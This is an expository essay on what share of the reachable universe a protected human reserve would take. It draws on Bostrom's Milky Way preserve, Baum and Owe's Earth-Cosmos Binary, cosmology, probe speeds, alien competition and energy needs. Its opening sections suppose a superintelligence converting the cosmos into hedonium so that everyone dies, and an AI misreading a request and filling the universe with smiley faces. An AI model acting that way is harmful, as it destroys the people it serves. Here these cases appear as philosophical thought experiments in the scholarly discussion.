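# How much of the reachable universe a protected human domain would need

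## The proposal to set aside a galaxy for humanity

Nick Bostrom (2014) suggested setting aside one galaxy for humanity in *Superintelligence*, a book about AI systems far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. In a short passage on what goal to give such a system, he argued that it could turn almost all of the accessible universe into whatever is morally best and still leave the Milky Way to humans and other Earth life. The moral sacrifice would be tiny compared with what could be achieved in the rest of the accessible universe, and the people alive at the time would keep their lives and probably gain much better ones.

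### Moral rightness, permissibility and hedonium

The passage comes from a chapter on indirect normativity, which means describing the right goal to an AI and leaving it to work out the content. Programmers would probably get the moral theory wrong if they wrote it into the machine directly, but a system that reasons better than they do might find the correct one. The chapter's main example is AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI with this goal does what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, and it acts only where those wishes agree.

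Bostrom compares this with two instructions that refer to morality itself. An AI under the "moral rightness" instruction does what is morally right, and gives human wishes only as much weight as the true morality does. An AI under the "moral permissibility" instruction rules out whatever morality forbids, then takes the remaining action that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer.

Permissibility may be much the safer of the two instructions for people, depending on which moral theory is true. If morality consists of a few constraints, such as a ban on killing, a great many futures satisfy them, and the AI can use human preferences to choose among those futures. But some moral theories permit only the best available action. If one of these is true, the AI has just one permitted action, or a few equally good ones, and human preferences make little or no difference. The AI then behaves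 much as it would under the stricter instruction.

Bostrom's illustration assumes a theory of this kind. Hedonistic consequentialism holds that an action is right, and permissible, only if no other feasible action would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that knew this to be true and followed the permissibility instruction might convert the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resource. In the *Science AMA series*, Bostrom suggested that the AI might make computronium, matter organized for the most efficient computation, and use it to run digital minds in states of euphoria. To save resources, it would leave out every mental faculty that pleasure does not require.

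Human brains do much besides feel pleasure, so simulating one is a wasteful way to produce pleasure, and keeping one alive in a body is presumably more wasteful. In the scenario in *Superintelligence*, everyone therefore probably dies, even though the AI has not malfunctioned and is acting on the correct moral theory.

If an AI converted everything to maximize pleasure, people would lose more than the rest of a normal lifespan, since a friendly superintelligence could have given them far longer and richer lives. Bostrom therefore considers converting everything except "a small preserve, say the Milky Way". A hundred billion galaxies would still be used to maximize pleasure, so the AI would achieve a "nearly-as-great good (in fractional terms)". Inside the preserve, civilizations could last for billions of years, and humans and other animals could thrive and perhaps develop into something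 posthuman.

Bostrom leans toward keeping the galaxy for humanity but concedes that this is wrong on the assumed theory, which forbids an action whenever a better one exists, however small the difference. Anyone who keeps it anyway does not give permissibility lexical priority, which would mean letting it override every other concern no matter how much is at stake on each side. Bostrom thinks such a person can still place great weight on morality.

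He also argues on tactical grounds that a plan that requires everyone's death may have no chance of adoption, so it could be morally better to promote a near-ideal plan that people would accept. In an endnote, he responds to the worry that this is manipulative by saying that one can openly admit the ideal would be better and still campaign for the compromise.

### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

The same arithmetic applies to any value, not just pleasure, that an AI could produce in greater quantity with more resources. Seth Baum and Andrea Owe made this general version explicit in *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (2022). They propose preserving Earth and some surrounding vicinity for humans and other Earth life, and "radically optimizing" the rest of the accessible cosmos for some conception of moral value. Radical optimization can go as far as rearranging a planet into one giant mind. Baum and Owe worked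 at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and circulated the paper as a preprint. A version under Baum's name alone appeared in the journal *Futures* in April 2026, according to Baum's *Publications* list. In *Greetings* (2026), Baum describes the proposal as keeping Earth and its vicinity in roughly their current condition.

Baum and Owe begin with a genie that grants one wish and can do anything the laws of physics allow. Unlike Bostrom's AI, which works out the true morality on its own, the genie cannot do moral reasoning, so humans have to choose the goal. Baum and Owe then ask whether humans should accept replacement by something superior in every morally relevant respect if it means that all humans die. One intuition favors accepting, because making things better is good and being human does not matter morally by itself. The opposing intuitions are that human extinction would be a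 terrible loss, that it is unfair to ask people to bring about the deaths of everyone they love, and that there is value in preserving things that already exist.

Baum and Owe find the arguments against favoring a species merely for being that species "absolutely compelling", so they cannot defend the reserve by saying that humans are worth more than whatever would replace them. They defend it mainly as a compromise. The Milky Way has perhaps 10^11 to 10^12 stars, and the universe has a similar number of galaxies. Even if only a small portion of the universe is accessible, those who want preservation could have the whole Solar System, or possibly the whole galaxy, and those who want optimization would still get almost everything.

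Each side gives something up, since no optimization happens near Earth and Earth life does not expand beyond its boundary. Baum and Owe play down the second loss by observing that humans have so far sent only five probes toward interstellar space. That seems a weak reason, because people have lacked the means to leave, and how little they have done so far is almost no evidence of what they would want if they had a genie.

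The compromise could also reduce the risk of conflict. People who disagree about what to do with the cosmos might fight over it, conceivably with nuclear weapons, and a division that every faction can accept would remove one motive. The reserve also hedges against AI error. If humans asked for happiness and the AI misread the request and filled the rest of the cosmos with worthless smiley faces, Earth would still be there, provided the boundary held. Baum and Owe call the overall case strong but not definitive, and they grant that anyone who thinks moral value should be maximized will find the reserve suboptimal.

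They leave three variables open, and each affects the calculation differently:

- The boundary fixes how much humanity keeps. Moving it from the Solar System to the edge of the Milky Way multiplies the number of stars inside by at least a hundred billion.
- The optimization criterion, which could be happiness, biodiversity or some mixture, determines how much value each withheld star would otherwise have produced.
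- What happens inside determines whether a given boundary is enough. Preservation in their sense allows change within limits. A population that stays near its present size can live within a much smaller boundary than one that grows for billions of years.

Baum and Owe trace the academic version of the idea to the "planetary parks" of Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck, who proposed in 2004 and 2006 that settlers on other planets leave some regions in their original state. A related idea appeared earlier in fiction, in Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1997), where biological humans have Earth while computerized intelligences live in simulated worlds on hardware spread through the Solar System. In his nonfiction book *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec suggested that AIs and enhanced humans would pursue their goals away from Earth and leave it to ordinary people. Charles Stross reversed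 the arrangement in his novel *Accelerando* (2005), in which advanced AIs occupy Earth and the inner Solar System and push humans outward. His version shows that people could receive generous resources and still lose the place they care about.

### The share and what it depends on

Bostrom's proposal and the Earth-Cosmos Binary both rely on a fraction. The numerator is the human domain, the region or quantity of resources reserved for humans, their descendants and other Earth life and exempt from optimization for moral value. Everything else within reach forms the optimized remainder. Then:

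share = resources of the human domain ÷ all reachable resources

By Bostrom's figures, one galaxy is about one hundred-billionth (10^-11) of the reachable universe. The philosopher Toby Ord's later count of roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies raises that share to 5 × 10^-11, which is still minute. Other choices can change the result much more.

The domain's share of the reachable universe depends on the unit. Counting galaxies gives the Milky Way the same weight as a dwarf galaxy with a small fraction of its stars. If the reachable universe has 10^22 stars, Baum and Owe's range for the Milky Way gives it a share between 10^-11 and 10^-10, so changing the unit from galaxies to stars makes little difference for a whole galaxy. The unit matters more for a small domain such as the Solar System, which has one star in 10^22. The Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts out of a reachable total of about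 4 × 10^46, so the Solar System's share of starlight is 10^-20, a hundred times its share of stars. Most stars are dimmer than the Sun, and both totals are rough. The sensible unit is whichever resource limits the production of value. If that is energy for computation, starlight is a better measure than the number of stars, though mass would be the better measure for an AI that could extract energy from matter more efficiently than stars do.

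The share of the reachable universe that a reserve takes up depends on how fast spacecraft can travel. Ord's 20 billion galaxies lie in what he calls the affectable universe, a sphere about 16.5 billion light-years in radius that contains everything a light signal sent now could ever reach. Ships are slower than light, and the expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of their range. The reachable universe, meaning the part that ships of a given top speed could reach if they left now, is therefore smaller, and a fixed reserve takes up more of it. If no ship could ever leave the Milky Way, Bostrom's reserve would be the whole reachable universe, leaving nothing to optimize. A reserve the size of the Solar System would still be a negligible share of the galaxy.

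The size of the reserve also depends on who counts as human. About 8 billion people are alive now. When Bostrom asks whose wishes an AI should extrapolate, he lists embryos, the dead, people not yet born, animals and digital minds among the doubtful cases, and suggests that one could start with living adults because the marginal cases around that group are relatively few. That reasoning does not carry over to the size of a reserve, because an upload, a human mind running as software, could be copied as fast as someone supplied the hardware. If copies count as humans with a place in the domain, the marginal cases could soon outnumber everyone else. Baum and Owe acknowledge that uploading blurs the line between preserving humans and replacing them, but leave the problem aside. Bostrom appears to take a broad view of who belongs in his reserve, since he includes posthumans.

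Proposed sizes for the domain probably differ most according to whether they are based on need, want or claim. Need covers what people require to live well, want covers anything more they would benefit from having, and claim covers what belongs to them by right, whether or not they have any use for it.

Bostrom describes the Milky Way as a place to accommodate "our own needs". With 10^11 stars, it would provide about a dozen for each person now alive, and with 10^12, more than a hundred. That is far more than people would need by any ordinary standard, unless the population grows enormously.

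How much humanity would want is harder to determine. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, describes human values as "quite resource-satiable" because, he argues, we would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred. Both options offer one galaxy on average, so a strong preference for the certain one implies that further galaxies are worth much less to us than the first. This is plausible for most human purposes, but the argument appeals to the reader's own preferences, and someone who valued every additional galaxy as much as the first would be indifferent between the two options.

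Humanity could claim more than either of these. *Superintelligence* refers repeatedly to "humanity's cosmic endowment", and anyone who took that phrase literally would put the human share at 100 percent and treat any resources used for optimization as a gift. Bostrom also argues more narrowly in his chapter that a project that launches the first superintelligence exposes the rest of humanity to a vast risk and owes them compensation, and that only a stake in the eventual benefits could be enough. This argument supports giving everyone a share but doesn't establish how large it should be. Shulman and Bostrom later considered a policy that leaves humans 0.01 percent of resources, which would still be two million of Ord's 20 billion galaxies.

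The remaining questions are whether the share is small and whether it stays small if the population grows, the ships are slow or people claim more than they need. Even a tiny share would not settle how much value is lost by keeping the reserve. The relevant quantity is the fractional loss, which is the value given up by keeping a human domain divided by the value of optimizing everything. If value rises in proportion to resources and the domain contributes none, the fractional loss equals the share. On other assumptions the two can differ. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, doubts that a fraction is the right measure at all, because what happens in the other galaxies does not depend on whether humans keep this one.

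## How much of the universe can be reached

Bostrom's preserve is a tiny share of the reachable universe only if a great many galaxies can be reached. The number of reachable galaxies is finite, and much smaller than the number visible through telescopes, because the expansion of space is accelerating.

### Why accelerating expansion limits travel

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates the limit from the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM. In this model, the acceleration comes from dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills space and keeps a constant density as space expands.

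Gravity holds galaxies and clusters together, so they stay the same size while the gaps between clusters grow. Cosmologists describe this growth with the scale factor, a(t), which is 1 today and will be 2 when the gap between two distant galaxies has doubled. Dividing an actual distance by the scale factor gives the comoving distance. Two distant galaxies stay at almost the same comoving distance forever, so comoving distances work like distances on a fixed map. The comoving volume a traveler can cover determines how many galaxies they can reach.

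Light crosses one light-year of space every year, but it covers less and less of the map. When the scale factor is 2, a year of travel covers only half a light-year of comoving distance. For light that leaves now, at time t₀, the total is:

comoving distance = ∫ c dt / a(t), from t₀ to infinity

The total distance covered on the map is finite only if a(t) grows fast enough. With constant dark energy, growth eventually becomes exponential, and lengths double every 12 billion years. Each 12 billion years of travel then covers half as much of the map as the previous 12 billion, so the distances add up to a finite total.

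Light leaving here today can eventually cover a comoving distance of 16.5 billion light-years. On a diagram with comoving distance across the page and time running upward, the edges of our future light cone (everything that light or anything slower could reach from here) become almost vertical at that distance. In about 150 billion years, the scale factor will be roughly 2,750 times today's value. Light that leaves then will cover a comoving distance of only 6 million light-years, too little to cross from one group of galaxies to the next.

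This limit is the edge of the affectable universe, and it is easy to confuse with other boundaries. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes the accessible region as the Hubble volume, the region where galaxies recede from us more slowly than light, which has a radius of 14.4 billion light-years. Light can cross that boundary because expansion also carries the light outward, and it can reach some galaxies that are receding faster than light. Using the Hubble volume would leave out about a third of the galaxies we could affect.

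Using the observable universe causes a much bigger error, in the opposite direction. Its radius is 46.4 billion light-years. The oldest light now arriving set out when the scale factor was close to zero, so each early year of travel covered a large distance as measured at today's scale. Adding the radius of the affectable universe gives 62.9 billion light-years, the farthest that light could travel between the Big Bang and the infinite future. Light from the Big Bang would already have covered about three quarters of that distance. The affectable universe therefore has less than 5 percent of the volume of the observable universe, and dividing by the larger volume makes a reserved galaxy's share about 22 times too small.

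A tighter limit applies to any project that has to bring its results back to one place. A ship can return only if it goes no farther than half the maximum distance, and the sphere of that radius contains about 2 billion galaxies. This limit probably doesn't apply to hedonium, since pleasure in one galaxy does not depend on contact with another, so the whole affectable universe seems to be the right starting point for Bostrom's example.

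### What the affectable universe contains

Ord starts from an estimate of 0.0009 galaxies in each cube of space a million light-years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which he rounds to 20 billion to reflect the uncertainty, and about 400 billion in the observable universe. Astronomers may have missed many small, faint galaxies. Finding them would raise the count but make the average galaxy smaller and fainter, so the estimate of available resources would grow by much less than the count.

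The 20 billion galaxies contain between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, with an average mass of about half the Sun's. The galaxies emit about 4 × 10^46 watts of starlight. Travelers could get to most of the reachable stars while stars are still shining. Within 30 billion years, a fleet traveling at constant speed would reach half of the galaxies it could ever reach, and within 100 billion years it would reach 99 percent of them.

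Stars hold very little of the mass in the affectable universe. Its total energy is equivalent to about 10^53 kilograms, of which 69 percent is dark energy. Dark matter and the thin plasma between galaxies make up 98 percent of the rest, and nobody knows how to use either. Stars will radiate less than a thousandth of their mass as light, while matter that spirals into a black hole radiates 5.7 percent. An AI with good enough engineering may therefore be able to collect far more energy than starlight provides.

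The table below gives the Milky Way's share of these totals in each unit. The galaxy's star count, 2.5 × 10^11, comes from *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilization could spread between galaxies. Its mass, a trillion Suns including dark matter, is a common rough estimate.

| Unit | Milky Way | Affectable universe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^-11 |
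| Stars | 2.5 × 10^11 | 10^22 | 2.5 × 10^-11 |
| Starlight | 4 × 10^37 W | 4 × 10^46 W | 10^-9 |
| Mass of all matter | 2 × 10^42 kg | 3 × 10^52 kg | 7 × 10^-11 |

The average galaxy emits about 2 × 10^36 watts of starlight, and the Milky Way emits 20 times that. The Milky Way's share is therefore 20 times larger when measured by starlight than by number of galaxies.

The figure for the Milky Way's share of reachable stars looks too low, probably because 10^22, the middle of Ord's range, overestimates the total. Dividing 4 × 10^46 watts among 10^22 stars gives each about 1 percent of the Sun's output, while the same calculation for the Milky Way gives about 40 percent. Stars elsewhere are unlikely to be that much dimmer on average. A total of about 2.5 × 10^20 stars would remove the discrepancy, and *Cosmic endowment* (Yudkowsky, 2017) uses a similar number, about 4 × 10^20. If the lower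 total is right, the Milky Way's share of stars is also about 10^-9.

Bostrom's "hundred billion galaxies" is five times Ord's count and closer to the number of bright galaxies in the observable universe, which Armstrong and Sandberg put at 1.7 × 10^11. It is also hard to reconcile with Bostrom's estimate, in a box on the cosmic endowment elsewhere in *Superintelligence*, that probes could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars at half the speed of light and 2 × 10^20 at 99 percent of it. Armstrong and Sandberg find 116 million reachable galaxies at the lower speed and 4.13 billion at the higher one, so Bostrom's star counts match these galaxy counts if each galaxy has about 50 billion stars. A hundred billion such galaxies would contain 5 × 10^21 stars, 25 times Bostrom's estimate for probes travelling at 99 percent of light speed.

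Bostrom has continued to use the smaller figures. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) gives 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, citing Armstrong and Sandberg. The correction makes little difference to the proposal. One galaxy in 4.13 billion is a share of 2.4 × 10^-10, which is 24 times the share implied by Bostrom's original count but still less than a billionth.

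### How travel speed changes the share

A ship that averages a fraction f of light speed covers f times the comoving distance that light does, so it can reach f³ times the volume that light can. Halving the speed cuts the number of reachable galaxies to an eighth.

| Average speed | Galaxies within reach | Share of one average galaxy | Milky Way's share by starlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light speed | 2 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^-11 | 10^-9 |
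| 50 percent | 2.5 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^-10 | 8 × 10^-9 |
| 10 percent | 2 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^-8 | 10^-6 |
| 2 percent | 1.6 × 10^5 | 6 × 10^-6 | 10^-4 |

These figures assume that the ship maintains its speed, but the expansion of the universe gradually slows a coasting ship relative to the galaxies it passes. The ship could make up the loss by running its engines, or by stopping at galaxies along the way and accelerating again. Ord expects the stops to take little time compared with the millions of years between them, so the average speed would be close to the top speed.

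A ship that coasts all the way covers as little as half the distance given by Ord's rule. Armstrong and Sandberg assume coasting, so their probes launched at half the speed of light travel about 4 billion light-years, compared with more than 8 billion under Ord's rule. This explains most of the difference between their 116 million galaxies and the 2.5 billion in the table. The rest comes from their lower estimate of the number of galaxies. With coasting probes, one galaxy is about 9 × 10^-9 of the reachable galaxies at half the speed of light and 1.3 × 10^-9 at 80 percent.

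Armstrong and Sandberg estimated how fast probes could travel, using designs that are compatible with known physics and that future engineers could plausibly build. Each probe carries a 30-gram machine that can copy itself from local materials on arrival. A fixed launcher near home supplies the initial speed, so the probe needs fuel only to brake at the other end, and the type of braking rocket determines how fast it can go. They assign 50 percent of light speed to probes that brake with nuclear fission, 80 percent to those that use fusion and 99 percent to those that use antimatter.

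The launches would take surprisingly little energy. The fusion version needs the most, about six hours of the Sun's output, collected by a swarm of solar panels that machines would build out of the planet Mercury. If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tons instead of 30 grams, the launches would need between several hundred and about 11,000 years of the Sun's output, depending on the rocket, which is still a short time on a cosmic scale.

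Armstrong and Sandberg admit that the fission design loses most of its braking ability if the reactor is even somewhat less efficient than they assume. At 99 percent of light speed, a speck of dust can destroy a probe, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy. But they also ignore easier ways of braking, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. For a superintelligence with millions of years to improve its ships, half the speed of light looks like a reasonable low estimate of their speed, and a tenth looks pessimistic.

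The cube rule holds only down to about 2 percent of light speed. A ship at that speed has a range of around 300 million light-years, the scale at which matter starts to be spread fairly evenly. At lower speeds, the number of galaxies within reach depends on what is nearby. The Virgo cluster, with about 1,000 galaxies, is 50 million light-years away, so a ship that averages 0.3 percent of light speed can reach it.

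The Local Group consists of the 55 or so galaxies that gravity binds to ours. A civilization that could not get beyond it would give up about 2 percent of its galaxies by reserving the Milky Way. It would give up a share of the starlight many times larger, because the Milky Way and Andromeda contain most of the group's stars.

A ship starting from Earth needs to travel at about 0.2 percent of light speed, or 600 kilometers per second, to escape the Milky Way's gravity. A civilization with slower ships might never leave, and Bostrom's reserve would then take everything within reach. Ord suggests that settlers could get around this by moving outward in stages to places where escape is easier, or by using the stray stars between galaxies as stepping stones. An AI that could turn galaxies into hedonium would presumably find a way to leave this one, so confinement to the Milky Way is unlikely.

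### If dark energy is not constant

The limit of 16.5 billion light-years assumes that dark energy keeps the same density forever. Physicists describe its behavior with a number, w, which is its pressure divided by its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1. If w stays fixed at some value above −1 and below −1/3, the scale factor eventually grows as a power of time:

a(t) ∝ t^(2/(3(1+w)))

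The exponent is greater than 1, so the integral for how far light travels in total is still finite. If w is above −1/3, the exponent is below 1 and the integral grows without limit, so light could eventually reach any galaxy.

Modest changes in w make little difference to the share. With Ord's values for the density of matter and dark energy, a constant w of −0.9 gives a radius of about 19 billion light-years and 1.6 times as many galaxies. At −0.8, the radius is about 24 billion light-years, with three times as many galaxies. At −1.1, it is about 14 billion light-years, with two thirds as many galaxies. In that case, the expansion would also eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms (the Big Rip). Across this range, one average galaxy is between 2 × 10^-11 and 8 × 10^-11 of the total.

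The more serious possibility is that w changes over time. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a telescope survey in Arizona, has measured tens of millions of galaxies and quasars to reconstruct how fast the universe expanded in the past. Researchers usually fit the results with a simple formula:

w(a) = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

Constant dark energy corresponds to w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger* (Cahill, 2025) quotes the DESI team's best fit to one combination of data as w₀ = −0.752 and w_a = −0.86. *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?* (Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) reports a preference for changing dark energy of 2.6 to 3.9 standard deviations, depending on which catalog of exploding stars researchers add. Physicists usually require five before they announce a discovery.

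Taken literally, Cahill's values would remove the limit. In the formula, w rises as the universe expands and passes −1/3 when distances are about 1.5 times today's. Dark energy would then thin out quickly, matter would dominate again, and expansion would slow, so light could eventually reach galaxies at any distance.

A straight line fitted to the past is weak support for that conclusion. Ahmad and colleagues warn that the formula can give unphysical results in the far future, and they tested alternatives better suited to extrapolation. Their own model, in which the acceleration is temporary, gained weak support over constant dark energy with one of three catalogs of exploding stars, while the other two were inconclusive. A model with a bell-shaped change in w gained moderate support with two catalogs. In that model w returns to a fixed value, and travel has a finite limit in all the examples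 they plot, where that value ranges from −1.2 to −0.8.

The physical meaning of the DESI results is also unclear. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that they establish only that the usual formula fits the data better when its values can change over time. This is some evidence that the expansion history differs from the standard model, but it does not show that dark energy is a changing substance, because a modified law of gravity could produce the same history.

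An uneven distribution of matter could also mislead astronomers. In *On the potential for inhomogeneities to mimic an evolving dark energy*, Macpherson and Valogiannis (2026) simulated a universe in which dark energy is constant on average and placed 20 observers in it, one of whom would have inferred values consistent with DESI's. However, *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) reviews many attempts to trace the signal to a single dataset or method, none of which succeeded.

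Some analyses of DESI data suggest that the universe's expansion is no longer accelerating. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) attributes this result to too few measurements of the nearby universe in the data they combined, and notes that this problem does not account for the separate evidence that dark energy is changing.

The universe might collapse if the changing part of dark energy faded and left a negative constant. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, examined one model and found a 93.8 percent preference for a transition that could end this way. That figure assumes their model, so it is not a 93.8 percent chance of collapse. In a collapsing universe, the time remaining would limit travel, and any reserve would end with the universe.

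Most of this uncertainty does not weaken the conclusion that one galaxy is a small share of the reachable universe. If dark energy is weakening, as the fits suggest, more galaxies come within reach and the Milky Way's share becomes even smaller. In practice, the gain would be limited. Ord points out that on very long journeys, most of the matter at the destination would probably have decayed before anyone arrived. In a large enough universe, travelers would also eventually reach territory that others had already claimed.

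### If other civilizations take part of it

All of these counts rest on the assumption that no other civilization has claimed the galaxies. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn state this assumption, but it may be wrong. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) argues that other civilizations have already claimed a large part of the universe.

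Humans appeared when the universe was only 13.8 billion years old, which looks very early. If advanced life depends on a series of unlikely steps, it should become more common as planets get older, and some stars will shine for trillions of years. Hanson and colleagues explain our early appearance with "grabby" civilizations, which expand, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent new civilizations from arising there. Once grabby civilizations fill the universe, no new ones can appear, so any civilization that arises has to do so early.

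The model has three parameters: how often grabby civilizations arise, how fast they expand, and how steeply the chance of one arising increases with time. Hanson and colleagues treat humanity's date as roughly typical of the dates when grabby civilizations begin. On average, other grabby civilizations already hold between a third and a half of the universe by then. Since astronomers see no sign of them, Hanson and colleagues infer that these civilizations must expand very fast.

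An empty sky is weak evidence that no fast-expanding civilization is on its way to Earth, because light from its first settlements would have only a limited head start over its ships. By Ord's calculation, a civilization that expands at half the speed of light becomes visible only when it has come half the distance to the observer. If it expanded at close to the speed of light, people would see it only shortly before it arrived.

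The physicist S. Jay Olson had already developed a similar model, used in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020), in which civilizations appear at random and spread outward in spheres at the same speed. If N is the average number of civilizations that have had time to reach a randomly chosen place, the fraction of the universe still unclaimed is e^-N. For between a third and a half of the universe to be claimed, N has to be only about 0.4 to 0.7, so even quite rare civilizations could claim that much.

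The loss to a latecomer can be much greater than half. Suppose rivals on all sides start now, travel at the same speed as humans and are 1.65 billion light-years away. The borders would form halfway, at a twentieth of the radius of the affectable universe. The volume inside would be 1/8,000 of the total and hold about 2.5 million galaxies, so one average galaxy would be 4 × 10^-7 of the human share.

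There are good reasons to doubt that the universe is this crowded. Humans look early only if planets around small, long-lived stars can produce advanced life, and nobody knows whether they can. If they cannot, there is much less for the model to explain. Treating humans as typical is also a strong assumption when we know of only one case.

Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that civilizations in about 2.6 million galaxies could have reached Earth by now if they had set out 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light. Apparently none did, which is evidence that civilizations are rare, but weaker evidence than it seems. If grabby civilizations prevent others from arising, people could only have evolved in a place that nobody had reached, so they would find their surroundings empty even in a crowded universe.

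Hanson and colleagues estimate that each grabby civilization ends up with between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If that range applied to humanity, one average galaxy would be between 3 × 10^-8 and 10^-5 of everything within reach. The Milky Way is 20 times as bright as the average galaxy, so even if humanity could reach only 100,000 galaxies, the Milky Way would produce only about 0.02 percent of their starlight. That is 200,000 times its share of the affectable universe if there were no other civilizations.

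## What people need and what a star can support

Even in so crowded a universe, reserving a whole galaxy would take 0.02 percent, and today's population could live well on far less than a galaxy. Suppose that each of 8 billion people uses 10 kilowatts (kW), counting both the energy they use at home and the energy used to produce everything they buy. That is roughly what the average American uses now. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts total world consumption in 2024 at about 2 × 10^13 watts, or about 2.5 kW per person.

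At 10 kW each, 8 billion people need 8 × 10^13 watts:

8 × 10^13 W ÷ 4 × 10^46 W = 2 × 10^-33 of reachable starlight

A reserve that covers only what today's people need would take a tiny share of the starlight within reach, however slow the ships are and whatever turns out to be true about dark energy or other civilizations. The share would be 2 × 10^-24 if nobody could ever leave the Milky Way and 2 × 10^-13 if nobody could leave the Solar System.

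The 10 kW leaves out the sunlight that grows food. Crops typically store 1 percent or less of the light that falls on them, so a person who eats 100 watts' worth of food needs at least another 10 kW of sunlight. Bostrom's preserve and the Earth-Cosmos Binary are meant for other Earth life too, and forests and oceans use far more sunlight. The smallest domain that would keep Earth's ecosystems going probably needs all the sunlight Earth intercepts, about 2 × 10^17 watts.

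### From Earth's sunlight to the Local Group

The table compares that domain with larger ones. Ord gives the power of Earth's sunlight, the Sun and the Milky Way. The Local Group figure is rougher, based on the assumptions that Andromeda is somewhat brighter than the Milky Way and that the smaller galaxies add little.

| Domain | Power (W) | Share of reachable starlight | Power per person now alive (W) | People it could supply at 10 kW each |
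|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need of today's population | 8 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^-33 | 10^4 | 8 × 10^9 |
| Sunlight Earth intercepts | 2 × 10^17 | 5 × 10^-30 | 2.5 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^13 |
| The Sun | 4 × 10^26 | 10^-20 | 5 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^22 |
| The Milky Way | 4 × 10^37 | 10^-9 | 5 × 10^27 | 4 × 10^33 |
| The Local Group | 10^38 | 3 × 10^-9 | 10^28 | 10^34 |

Earth's sunlight alone would make everyone very rich by present standards. Carl Shulman, who studies the economics of advanced AI, assumes that very efficient solar panels could capture 5 or 10 percent of it. He estimates that this would provide about a million watts per person, 400 times current use. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and a whole body on about 100. If machines became as efficient as biology, each person's million watts could power AI equivalent to 50,000 human brains, or 10,000 human-sized robots. Most of the sunlight would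 still reach the oceans, forests and fields.

A reserve this small would be hard to protect from its neighbors, though. Outside the reserve, the AI might surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of machines that captures a star's light. Wright (2023) points out in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a sphere that uses energy for something like computation has to radiate all of it away. Suppose the sphere sits inside Earth's orbit, has a gap that lets Earth's sunlight through, and sheds its heat equally in all directions. Earth would then receive its normal sunlight plus about the same amount of power as infrared, which would make the planet uninhabitable. The AI could point its radiators elsewhere or build a smaller swarm. It could also leave the Sun alone and give up 10^-20 of reachable starlight.

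The Sun is slowly getting brighter, and in roughly a billion years Earth will probably be too hot for oceans. A population could last for the billions of years Bostrom imagines by moving to a small red star. A star with a thousandth of the Sun's output would still emit five billion times the power that 8 billion people need at 10 kW each, and the smallest red stars burn for trillions of years. Adding one to the reserve would take one more star out of 10^22.

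If everyone alive today shared the Sun's entire power output equally, each person would have a quarter as much power as the sunlight that now falls on Earth. It is hard to call that much power a need, and the Milky Way would give each person a hundred billion times more.

The reason to extend the reserve from the Milky Way to the Local Group is more about borders than power. Andromeda is due to merge with our galaxy, so a reserve of the Milky Way alone would eventually have optimized stars mixed in with its own. The Local Group has a much better natural border because, in about 150 billion years, expansion will have carried every other galaxy out of reach. Ord notes that a disaster in one group could then no longer spread to another. Keeping the whole group would take two or three times as much starlight as keeping the Milky Way.

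### Ten billion people or ten trillion trillion uploads

The table assumes that people could use all of a star's light. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) gives two often-quoted figures for how many people a star can support, and they differ by a factor of 10^15.

The low figure is 10^10 biological humans around an average star. Bostrom assumes this figure rather than deriving it. He offers it for readers who doubt that a computer could run a human mind, and he wants it to be low enough for them to accept.

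The high figure is for uploads. Bostrom takes an estimate from Robert Bradbury, who wrote about "Matrioshka brains" (computers built as nested shells around a star), that one star and a planet's mass of advanced hardware could perform 10^42 operations per second. He then divides by the brain's processing rate, which he puts at 10^17 operations per second or less:

10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^25 uploads per star

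It would be natural to conclude that uploads are a million billion times cheaper than people. Dividing the Sun's output by each population shows otherwise:

- 4 × 10^26 W ÷ 10^25 uploads = 40 W per upload
- 4 × 10^26 W ÷ 10^10 people = 4 × 10^16 W per person

An upload on these assumptions uses about twice as much power as a brain. The biological figure is so low because it leaves nearly all of the star's light unused. If the biological population used all of it at 10 kW each, one Sun-like star would support 4 × 10^22 people, which is 4 × 10^12 times the low figure. The remaining factor of 250 between the biological and upload figures comes from reducing the power per person from 10 kW to 40 W. That factor overstates how much less power uploaded minds need, because the 10 kW covers houses, travel and manufactured goods, while the 40 W covers only thinking.

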